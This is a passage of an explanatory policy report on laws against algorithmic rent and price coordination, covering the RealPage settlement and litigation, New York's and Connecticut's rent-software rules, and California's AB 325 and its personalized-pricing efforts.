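Shared software can solve this problem for the landlords. If both give their records to the same program, it can recommend a rent of $2,200 to each. They don't have to talk to each other, as long as each expects the other to usually follow the advice. The 180 households that still rent there each pay $200 more a month, and another ten have to live elsewhere.

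Software can also keep rents high by reacting quickly. If the Oak cuts its rent to $2,000 and the Elm takes a year to notice, the Oak earns an extra $2,000 a month for that year. If the Elm's software matches the cut after one month, the Oak earns the extra $2,000 only once, then earns $8,000 a month less than before the cut. A landlord who expects this won't cut the rent. Software may be able to match cuts using advertised rents alone, so taking out private data doesn't remove the whole risk.

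Neither method works well if renters have plenty of other choices. If ten more buildings nearby charged $2,000, the Oak and the Elm would lose most of their applicants at $2,200. RealPage says its software covers about 2 percent of rental apartments in New York State, or 3 percent of those in buildings with at least five apartments, and no more than 21 percent in any one area. Those figures are a serious objection to the claim that RealPage alone has pushed up rents across New York. But they leave out other companies' software, and the share can be much higher among, say, the new towers in one neighborhood than across a larger area.

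### Estimates of the effect on rents

The largest estimate of what algorithmic pricing costs US renters comes from President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, which put the total at nearly $4 billion in 2023, according to Common Dreams. The council estimated an average cost of about $70 a month for each apartment whose landlord used such software. It modeled what landlords would charge with and without coordination rather than measuring rents before and after they adopted the software, so the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

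The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim had a lower estimate, about $25 a month per apartment. They found that rents rose faster in buildings that used pricing software than in other buildings when the market was strong, and fell faster when it was weak, which supports RealPage's claim that its software helps landlords respond to demand. But when they tested whether each landlord seemed to be maximizing only its own profit, the data fit coordination better. Both estimates are national, so neither measures the software's effect on rents in New York.

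RealPage's marketing is often cited as evidence too. According to Common Dreams, the journalist David Dayen wrote that the company had promised landlords a "revenue lift between 3% to 7%". This sales claim doesn't show where the extra revenue came from. In the example, the Oak's revenue rises by 4.2 percent if both buildings charge $2,200. It would rise by 5.3 percent if better forecasts helped the Oak fill its last five apartments at $2,000. Both increases fit the promise, but only the first would leave tenants worse off.

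RealPage blames high rents on a housing shortage and says its software recommends lower rents when demand falls. New York City does have a shortage. In a separate case about brokers' fees, the Second Circuit noted that both sides agreed rental demand there keeps outpacing supply. But a shortage doesn't rule out coordination among landlords, which is easier to sustain when renters have few alternatives.

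### The federal settlement

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. They accused the company of agreeing with landlords to share sensitive data and align rents, and of monopolizing, or trying to monopolize, the market for this kind of software (Federal Register, 2025).

On 24 November 2025 the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement that would let RealPage keep selling its software under new limits:

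- RealPage can't use competitors' current private data to recommend rents.
- It can train its models on older private data. The law firm Paul Weiss' *Practical Takeaways From the DOJ’s Algorithmic Pricing Settlement* explains that this data must be at least 12 months old and can't include prices or localized information.
- It must make sure that certain features of the software don't help competing landlords align their rents.
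- It must stop passing sensitive data between competitors. The settlement also aims to deter such exchanges elsewhere, such as at meetings on pricing that rival landlords attend.

RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap, and the settlement needed a court's approval. Paul Weiss notes that the settlement left the states' claims unresolved. RealPage later argued that the federal settlement had made those claims moot, and the states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

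Renters had brought a separate class action. In an earlier round of settlements, 26 landlords agreed to pay a total of $141.8 million, according to Patterson Belknap. A federal court has since approved a settlement worth nearly $360 million to renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Payments this large suggest that the defendants took the claims seriously but don't prove that the software raised rents, because companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

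### What New York's law prohibits

Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S.7882 on 16 October 2025. Multifamily Dive (2026) reports that New York was the first state to ban landlords from using pricing algorithms to set rents, though several cities had already done so. The law added section 340-b to the General Business Law as part of the Donnelly Act, New York's main antitrust statute.

Under ordinary antitrust law, a prosecutor who accuses two landlords of fixing rents has to prove that they agreed to fix them. Charging the same rent isn't enough, because competitors often arrive at similar prices independently. Section 340-b makes the state's case much easier to prove by treating a landlord's use of certain software as an unlawful agreement in itself.

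The law applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", which means that it does all of these things:

1. It collects past or current rents, supply levels, or lease end and renewal dates from two or more landlords.
2. It analyzes that information by computer, which includes using it to train an algorithm.
3. It recommends rents, renewal terms, occupancy levels or other lease terms to a landlord.

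A landlord may not set or adjust rents or other lease terms based on such a recommendation. Landlords violate this rule only if they act "knowingly or with reckless disregard", so an honest mistake about how the software works might be a defense. Another provision, aimed at companies such as RealPage, forbids anyone to help landlords agree not to compete, "including by operating or licensing" software that performs a coordinating function.

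A program that collects data from just one landlord is legal. A website that lists average rents in each neighborhood is legal too, as long as it doesn't recommend what to charge. The law also exempts software used to calculate rent or income limits under rent stabilization and government affordable-housing programs.

The penalties are far heavier than those for leaving out the notice on personalized prices. According to RealPage's brief, a violation is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million for a company, or a fine of up to $100,000 and up to four years in prison for an individual. The attorney general can seek the same sums in a civil case.

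### Why public data counts

The definition covers rents collected "from" two or more landlords, whether or not those rents were private. It doesn't exempt old data, although courts have usually considered old data less dangerous to competition, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out in Multifamily Dive.

A court could read "from" more narrowly, to mean data that landlords give a software company, not data the company copies from their advertisements. Wilson Sonsini's summary suggests this reading by describing "pooling" data that different owners provide. But the text doesn't require landlords to provide the data, and one of the bill's sponsors accepted the broader reading. Asked in the Assembly about small landlords who use ChatGPT to analyze online listings, he said this "may fit the profile of price fixing", according to RealPage's brief. He also conceded that such a landlord isn't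 really colluding with anyone.

A law limited to private data would have had little effect on RealPage's current software, which the company says no longer uses competitors' private data to recommend rents. It would also have done nothing about software that keeps rents high by spotting and matching rent cuts that competitors advertise.

The drawback of the broad reading is that the law then covers conduct with no realistic effect on competition. Suppose the owner of one apartment asks a chatbot to read 20 listings and suggest a rent. The chatbot has collected rents from several landlords, analyzed them and recommended a price, so the owner breaks the law by following its advice, even though she could legally read the same listings and choose the same rent herself. RealPage claims that averaging those rents in a spreadsheet would be illegal too, but this is less convincing because an average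 isn't a recommendation.

### Connecticut's narrower rule

Connecticut also restricts rent-setting software, as Bershteyn and colleagues note. The rule targets landlords who set rents or occupancy levels with software that analyzes competitors' nonpublic data. Governor Ned Lamont signed it in November 2025 as part of House Bill 8002, a housing bill, and it appears to have applied since 1 January 2026. It is separate from the state's 2026 ban on personalized pricing.

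That limit is the main difference from New York's law. The owner who asks a chatbot about public listings has nothing to fear in Connecticut, but a large landlord can also use software that tracks every advertised rent in the city. Connecticut's approach is closer to the federal settlement, although the settlement binds only RealPage:

| What the software uses to recommend a rent | New York's law as written | Connecticut's rule | RealPage's federal settlement |
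|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord's own records | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Competitors' advertised rents | Banned on the broad reading | Allowed | Allowed |
| Competitors' current private data | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| A model trained on competitors' private data from over a year ago | Banned | Probably banned | Allowed, without prices or localized data |

Connecticut's rule seems to fit the evidence better, because the accusations against RealPage were mainly about private data. New York's would be more effective if software can keep rents high using advertisements alone. Economic theory suggests this is possible, but the lawsuits and estimates so far mostly concern software that pooled private records.

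### RealPage's case against New York

RealPage sued Attorney General Letitia James on 26 November 2025, before the law took effect. She agreed not to enforce it against RealPage or its customers until the court ruled on a preliminary injunction, according to Bershteyn and colleagues.

RealPage's main argument is that a recommended rent is advice, and that the First Amendment protects advice even when software produces it. The company compares its product to a magazine article about which headphones to buy, which it says the state couldn't ban just because readers might act on it. RealPage also argues that the law discriminates among speakers and opinions. It says a tenant may use a chatbot to work out what rent to offer, but a landlord may not use one to work out what to ask for. The law also allows software that calculates rent limits for affordable housing while banning advice meant to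 increase profits.

The point about tenants shows how broad the law is, but it doesn't show that the state is hostile to an opinion. Antitrust law is meant to stop sellers from coordinating, and one tenant's offer doesn't create that risk. The affordable-housing exemption also makes sense because a program that calculates a legal maximum rent doesn't help landlords avoid competition.

James replies that the law regulates conduct, not speech. In a February 2026 filing, she argued that landlords who use the recommendations enter a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement (MLex, *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge*, 2026). In such a scheme, competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a company they all deal with (the hub) instead of directly. She also warned that RealPage's theory would weaken antitrust enforcement in general (May, *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could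 erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*, 2026).

Her warning is reasonable because nearly all price-fixing involves speech. The First Amendment wouldn't protect the managers of the Oak and the Elm if they agreed by phone to charge $2,200, and having a program pass on the number shouldn't change that. But the state's law doesn't require an agreement, which makes it harder to defend. Her argument is strong when two rivals pool their private records and knowingly follow the same advice, but weak when the owner of one apartment consults a chatbot.

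RealPage says that New York could simply enforce its existing ban on price-fixing. According to its brief, James's office investigated the company's software in 2022 and 2023 and closed the case without acting. The company also relies on *Gibson v. Cendyn*, in which the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2025 that hotels in Las Vegas hadn't restrained trade by licensing the same pricing software. That ruling is less helpful to RealPage than it looks, because the court was interpreting existing antitrust law, and a state that thinks that law too weak can pass a stricter one. If anything, the ruling helps James explain why New York needed a new law.

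RealPage had made a similar free-speech argument against a ban in Berkeley, California. In April 2025 a federal judge declined to block the ban immediately because she wanted to know more about how the software worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *RealPage Unlikely to Halt City of Berkeley’s AI Rent Pricing Ban* (2025).

### The September injunction

Judge Valerie Caproni, of the federal district court in Manhattan, granted RealPage a preliminary injunction on 29 September 2026. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that she held the recommendations to be commercial speech, rejecting both James's main argument, that they are not speech, and RealPage's, that they are not commercial speech. The law therefore had to pass intermediate scrutiny instead of the strict scrutiny RealPage wanted, and she found that it would probably fail.

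The judge called the decision a "close call" and found RealPage only "marginally" likely to succeed, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. A preliminary injunction is based partly on a prediction about who will win, so she could still uphold the law after seeing more evidence.

The order blocks the provision that forbids landlords from setting rents based on recommendations from software with a coordinating function, but not the whole law. PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) also describes the ruling as blocking only part of the law. The separate provision on helping landlords agree not to compete apparently remains in force.

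It is unclear how much that provision can do alone. RealPage reads it as a ban on licensing the software at all, but its text forbids helping landlords reach "an agreement", and the blocked provision is the one that treats following the software's advice as an agreement. Without the blocked provision, James might have to prove that landlords actually agreed, much as she would under older antitrust law.

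It is unclear from public accounts of the ruling whom the order protects. RealPage asked the judge to block the law for everyone or, failing that, for itself and its customers. The order seems more likely to cover only RealPage and its customers, because in 2025 the Supreme Court sharply limited federal judges' power to protect people who aren't parties to a case. A landlord who uses a competitor's software would need to check the injunction's terms before relying on it.

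James asked the court in October to reconsider and lift the injunction, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*. RealPage urged the judge to keep it in place, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. No decision appears to be public as of 5 December 2026.

A housing law can survive intermediate scrutiny. In July 2026 the Second Circuit applied that standard to a New York City law that regulates brokers' fees and forbids landlords to make tenants hire a broker. The judges found that the law burdened commercial speech but upheld it, according to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit rejects constitutional challenges to NYC broker fee law*. New York could improve section 340-b's chances of being upheld by amending it to cover only private data or to exempt small landlords. Either change would address the chatbot example,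 but limiting the law to private data would leave RealPage's current software legal.

### Why both rulings can stand

A year before Caproni's ruling, her colleague Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the retailers' suit against the eleven-word notice. Both cases raised First Amendment claims, but Rakoff could apply the lenient Zauderer test while Caproni applied intermediate scrutiny because the two laws do different things. The Act requires sellers to disclose a fact about their own prices but still lets them use any algorithm. Section 340-b stops landlords from acting on a recommendation that RealPage wants to sell them.

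*Sorrell*, the case on prescribing records, didn't help the retailers, but it is a much better precedent for RealPage. New York limits how landlords can use RealPage's analysis, as Vermont limited how drug companies could use those records.

The rulings also came at different stages. Rakoff dismissed the retailers' complaint outright, while Caproni decided only, and narrowly, that RealPage would probably win. Even if the rulings conflicted, neither judge would have to follow the other, because only a higher court can bind them both.

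Caproni's reasoning could still threaten the One Fair Price Act, New York's pending ban on personalized pricing, which Devlin names as one of the laws most exposed to it. The provision Caproni blocked was a rule about how landlords set prices, but she treated it as a limit on speech because it restricted their use of RealPage's advice. The same reasoning could weaken the state's natural defense of the ban, which is that it regulates prices and not speech.

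A software company that recommends a price for each shopper could make the same argument as RealPage. A supermarket whose own software changes prices automatically would find that argument harder to make, because nobody in the store receives advice and shoppers see only the price they have to pay.

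## California's law on shared pricing algorithms

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 325 on 6 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It amends the Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust statute, which dates from 1907 and has changed little since, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025). AB 325 covers every industry, but a business breaks it only by joining an actual agreement to restrain trade or by coercing someone else. New York's rent law, by contrast, applies only to landlords and treats following a program's recommendations as an unlawful agreement in itself.

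### The two bans

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), defines a "common pricing algorithm" as "any methodology" that meets three conditions:

1. Two or more persons, which includes companies, use it.
2. It uses "competitor data".
3. It recommends, aligns, stabilizes, sets or otherwise influences a price or a "commercial term".

Under the law, commercial terms include availability, output and level of service, so a program that recommended how many seats rival airlines should offer would count as a shared pricing algorithm. Prices include pay, so a program that recommended to rival hospitals what to pay nurses would also count.

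Merely using such an algorithm isn't illegal. The first ban forbids using or distributing one as part of a contract, trust or conspiracy in restraint of trade. The second applies to anyone who uses or distributes one and "coerces another person to set or adopt" the price or term it recommends for similar products or services in California. Distribution includes licenses and subscriptions, so both bans can apply to software vendors as well as their customers.

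According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier, broader version would have made it illegal to supply such an algorithm to several businesses if the supplier meant it to guide their prices for similar products. That would have covered much ordinary pricing software, even without any agreement.

The Office of Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry (2025), who wrote the bill, said that Senate amendments limited liability to cases where a business is forced to follow the algorithm. That is true only of the second ban, since willing members of a price-fixing scheme break the first. Her office also mentioned safe harbors for small businesses and consumers who use these tools unknowingly, but the final text excludes only the "end consumer". A small business has no special protection, although one that doesn't know its software uses rivals' data is unlikely to have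 agreed with those rivals on prices.

### What a complaint must allege

AB 325 also changes what people must write in a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. This may matter more than either ban.

Federal courts are strict about such complaints in antitrust cases. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The US Supreme Court held that a complaint must include facts that make an agreement plausible. The customers' complaint failed because it mainly described companies behaving alike, which each could have chosen to do for its own reasons.

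California's new rule also requires an agreement to be "plausible", but a complaint need not include facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". Suppose five hotels near an airport use the same pricing software, and their rates rise by 15 percent in a month when many of their rooms are empty. The hotels may have agreed to follow the software, or each may have decided independently that its advice was good. If guests sue, a federal judge might dismiss their complaint because it doesn't make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. Under AB 325, the guests don't have to rule out independent decisions as long as an agreement is plausible.

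The difference matters because the best evidence is usually private. Guests can't read the vendor's contracts or emails, or find out what data its software uses, until a court lets them demand those records. If the judge dismisses the complaint first, guests never see them. The Assembly committee similarly called algorithmic price-fixing "even more difficult to detect, let alone prove in court".

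The Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763* sums up the change as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". The lower standard applies to every claim under the Cartwright Act, including those that don't involve an algorithm, such as a claim that two contractors met in person to rig bids. It doesn't change what the guests would have to prove at trial.

The rule may also help fewer people than it seems to, because companies can often move large class actions to federal court, where judges generally apply federal pleading rules even to claims under state law. The rule should therefore be most useful in cases that stay in California's courts, such as those the state attorney general files there.

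### Penalties

Newsom signed a companion bill, SB 763, on the same day. It raised the Cartwright Act's maximum fines and added a civil penalty:

| | Before 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Criminal fine for a company | $1 million | $6 million |
| Criminal fine for an individual | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Civil penalty for each violation | None | $1 million |

The maximum criminal fine rises to twice the gain or loss from the violation if that is more, according to a California Legislature analysis. A company whose price-fixing brought in $5 million could pay $10 million. Individuals still face up to three years in prison, according to Winston & Strawn's *California Strengthens Its Antitrust Law with Stiffer Penalties* (2025).

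Only the attorney general or a district attorney can seek the new civil penalty. Crowell & Moring's *California Increases Antitrust Penalties* (2025) notes that Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsored SB 763 and that his office stands to benefit from the penalties it recovers. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* explains that the remedies are cumulative. One scheme can therefore lead to a criminal fine, a civil penalty and damages for the people it overcharged.

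### Three cases

In the first case, two rival hotels send one vendor their private records of bookings and room rates, and its software recommends a rate to each. The software is plainly a common pricing algorithm. The hotels break the first ban if they have agreed to let it coordinate their rates, even if they have never spoken to each other. Good evidence of such an agreement would be that the vendor promised each hotel that the other would follow the recommendations, and both then signed up. Without such evidence, the state or the guests could argue that the exchange of private data was itself an agreement that harmed competition, but they would probably have to show its effect on rates.

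In the second, the two hotels buy the same software but decide alone. Neither knows or cares whether the other follows the advice, and each rejects it when it seems wrong. They haven't broken the law, even if their rates end up the same, because they haven't agreed on anything or coerced anyone. Two New York landlords who relied on the same kind of recommendations would violate that state's rent law as written. The Ninth Circuit's decision in favor of the Las Vegas hotels supports the California hotels' position, although it was based on federal law, which California's courts often consult but don't have to follow. The California hotels' main risk is the expense of a lawsuit that isn't dismissed early.

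In the third, one shop sets its prices with an algorithm that it built and nobody else uses. AB 325 doesn't apply, because a common pricing algorithm needs at least two users. The shop can check its rivals' websites every hour and match their prices. It can also charge each shopper a different price, since AB 325 doesn't regulate personalized pricing.

The law is harder to apply to a franchise. For example, a hotel brand might give its own pricing software to 50 hotels, each a separately owned business, and some of them may compete in the same city. If the brand makes them all charge the recommended rate, an owner who objects could try to sue under the second ban.

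### Coercion and public data

The law doesn't define coercion. A vendor that threatens to cut off any hotel that rejects its advice has probably coerced its customers. Coercion is harder to judge when a vendor's software applies each new rate automatically unless a manager objects in writing within an hour, because the manager is free to refuse but rarely will when busy.

An online marketplace might recommend a price to each seller and move those who charge more to the bottom of its search results. A seller could lose most of her sales that way. Shoppers could save money, but the second ban can apply even when the recommended price is low. A court would have to decide how much pressure amounts to coercion, and whether a marketplace may rank cheaper products first.

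Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* argues that the law may not prohibit much that the Cartwright Act didn't already cover, because a violation requires a conspiracy or coercion. This is convincing for the first ban, since fixing prices was already illegal with or without software. The second ban may add more. The law firm Pillsbury reads it as a separate offense, under which the coerced hotel could sue without showing that any rivals had agreed to fix prices.

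The law also doesn't make clear whether public data counts as "competitor data." It doesn't define the term or limit it to private records, so the natural reading includes a rate that a hotel advertises on its website. The question matters less than it does under New York's rent law, because using the data isn't illegal in California without an agreement or coercion. But if rivals agreed to follow software that tracked only advertised prices, then on the natural reading they couldn't defend themselves by arguing that the prices were public.

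### Will the law deter useful software?

In support of the law, the Assembly committee argues that price-fixers have always adopted new technology, from telephones to email, and that antitrust law has adapted each time. Software lets many more companies coordinate without meeting. On this view, it would be odd if rivals could avoid liability by using a program to fix prices that their managers couldn't legally fix themselves.

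The main objection is that fear of lawsuits will make businesses give up software that helps their customers. Suppose a hotel would fill 50 rooms on a slow Tuesday at $140 each. Its software predicts the slow night and suggests $110, and the hotel fills 70. Its revenue rises from $7,000 to $7,700, and guests pay $30 less per room. If the owner drops the software because a competitor uses it too, the hotel earns less and its guests pay more.

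The two bans don't threaten that owner, because he decides his own rates, but the pleading rule might. If rates in his city rise together one summer, guests could sue every hotel that uses the software, and he might have to hand over years of records before a judge accepted that he had acted alone. A small hotel might well settle or cancel its subscription.

Vendors can reduce this risk by selling software that uses only a hotel's own bookings. Such software isn't a common pricing algorithm, however many hotels license it, because it uses no competitor data. The hotel in the example might be able to predict a slow Tuesday from its own bookings alone. The objection is stronger for a new hotel, which has no booking history and would learn a lot from its neighbors' rates.

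AB 325 also seems less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge like RealPage's than New York's rent law is, because it still lets businesses sell, buy and follow a program's advice. It punishes agreements and coercion, which are much harder to defend as speech.

### The inquiry into personalized pricing

California has no law like AB 325 for personalized pricing, so the attorney general is relying on the state's general privacy law. In *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (California Attorney General's Office, 27 January 2026), Bonta announced that he was sending letters to unnamed retailers, grocers and hotels with a significant online presence. He asks the companies how they use personal information to set prices, what they tell the public about it, what price tests they have run, and how they comply with laws on algorithmic pricing, competition and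 civil rights.

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets businesses use personal information only for purposes that consumers would reasonably expect. Bonta calls this the "purpose limitation principle" and says that a business may violate it by using data to set individual prices. For example, a shopper who gives a store her address for a delivery probably doesn't expect the store to charge her more because she lives in an expensive neighborhood.

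It is less clear how the principle applies when the shopper has some warning. Members of a loyalty club generally expect coupons based on their purchases. If a store stated beside each price that it had used the shopper's data, it could argue that she now expected this. In his announcement, Bonta says the practice may be illegal "when conducted without proper disclosure or beyond reasonable expectations", which suggests that disclosure matters. California's privacy law might therefore work somewhat like New York's notice requirement, but without required wording or placement.

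No findings, settlement or lawsuit from the inquiry appears to be public as of 5 December 2026. On 29 October Bonta announced that Lyft would pay $1.8 million, but *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) shows that the case was about customers who couldn't use Lyft's app to opt out of the sale of their data, not fares. Ten months without a public result isn't unusual. Bonta began a similar inquiry into streaming services in January 2024 and announced its first settlement, with Sling TV, 21 months later.

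### The bills that failed

Assemblymember Chris Ward has tried twice to ban personalized pricing. His first bill, AB 446, reached the Senate floor in 2025 after a committee narrowed it to grocery stores. He then shelved it, according to Zohar, who analyzed his second bill for the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

Ward introduced that second bill, AB 2564, in February 2026. His office's *Assemblymember Ward Reintroduces Legislation to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (2026) argued that no state or federal law stopped companies from using the data they collect to change their own prices. That appears to conflict with Bonta's announcement four weeks earlier, but the two views are compatible if the privacy law forbids only pricing that shoppers wouldn't expect. Under Ward's bill, Bonta would not have had to prove what shoppers expect.

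The bill would have barred retailers from setting customized prices for goods by analyzing personal information. Its final version, which GovBuddy's *AB 2564* (2026) reproduces, also banned "random variations in prices to different consumers" on websites and apps. A random price test like Instacart's would therefore have been illegal even if the software used no information about the shoppers.

Ward's bill would have allowed more discounts than New York's One Fair Price Act. A store could have offered a discount on a coat left in an online cart if everyone with the same coat in their cart got the offer and the store used no other data about them. Similar exemptions covered discounts for first-time visitors and members about to cancel, and discounts based on past purchases or saved items.

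These exemptions didn't satisfy business groups. The Orange County Business Council (2026) objected that each came with several conditions. Novak (2026) reports in *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* that Rachel Michelin of the California Retailers Association said the bill threatened discounts that customers choose to use. State Senator Chris Cabaldon went further and said the bill "erases the ability of small and medium-sized retailers to offer discounts."

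Cabaldon was wrong about the bill, which would still have let any shop hold a sale or run a loyalty program. But a retailer would have needed to be able to show that a cart discount depended only on the cart. A small shop that rents its marketing software might not know what other data the software uses.

Consumer Watchdog's *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies After CA Assembly Buys Into Small Business Fear* replies that small businesses rarely buy data and run it through pricing algorithms. It also cites a test by the group in which two people requested the same Lyft ride at the same time and one paid $5 more. The group doesn't know why, and the bill covered only goods, so it wouldn't have applied to the fare.

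The Assembly passed the bill by 42 votes to 21 in May, and the Senate passed an amended version by 22 to 14 on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026). The Assembly had until midnight to approve the Senate's changes but did not vote on them, and the bill failed when the session ended.

The next session begins on 7 December 2026, and Ward or another lawmaker would have to introduce a new bill. Michelin says that she hopes to begin with the areas of agreement and that California should act if sellers use personal information to charge someone unfairly high prices. Under a bill limited to price increases, a seller could raise the public price and send discounts to everyone else, a problem Maryland and Connecticut already have.
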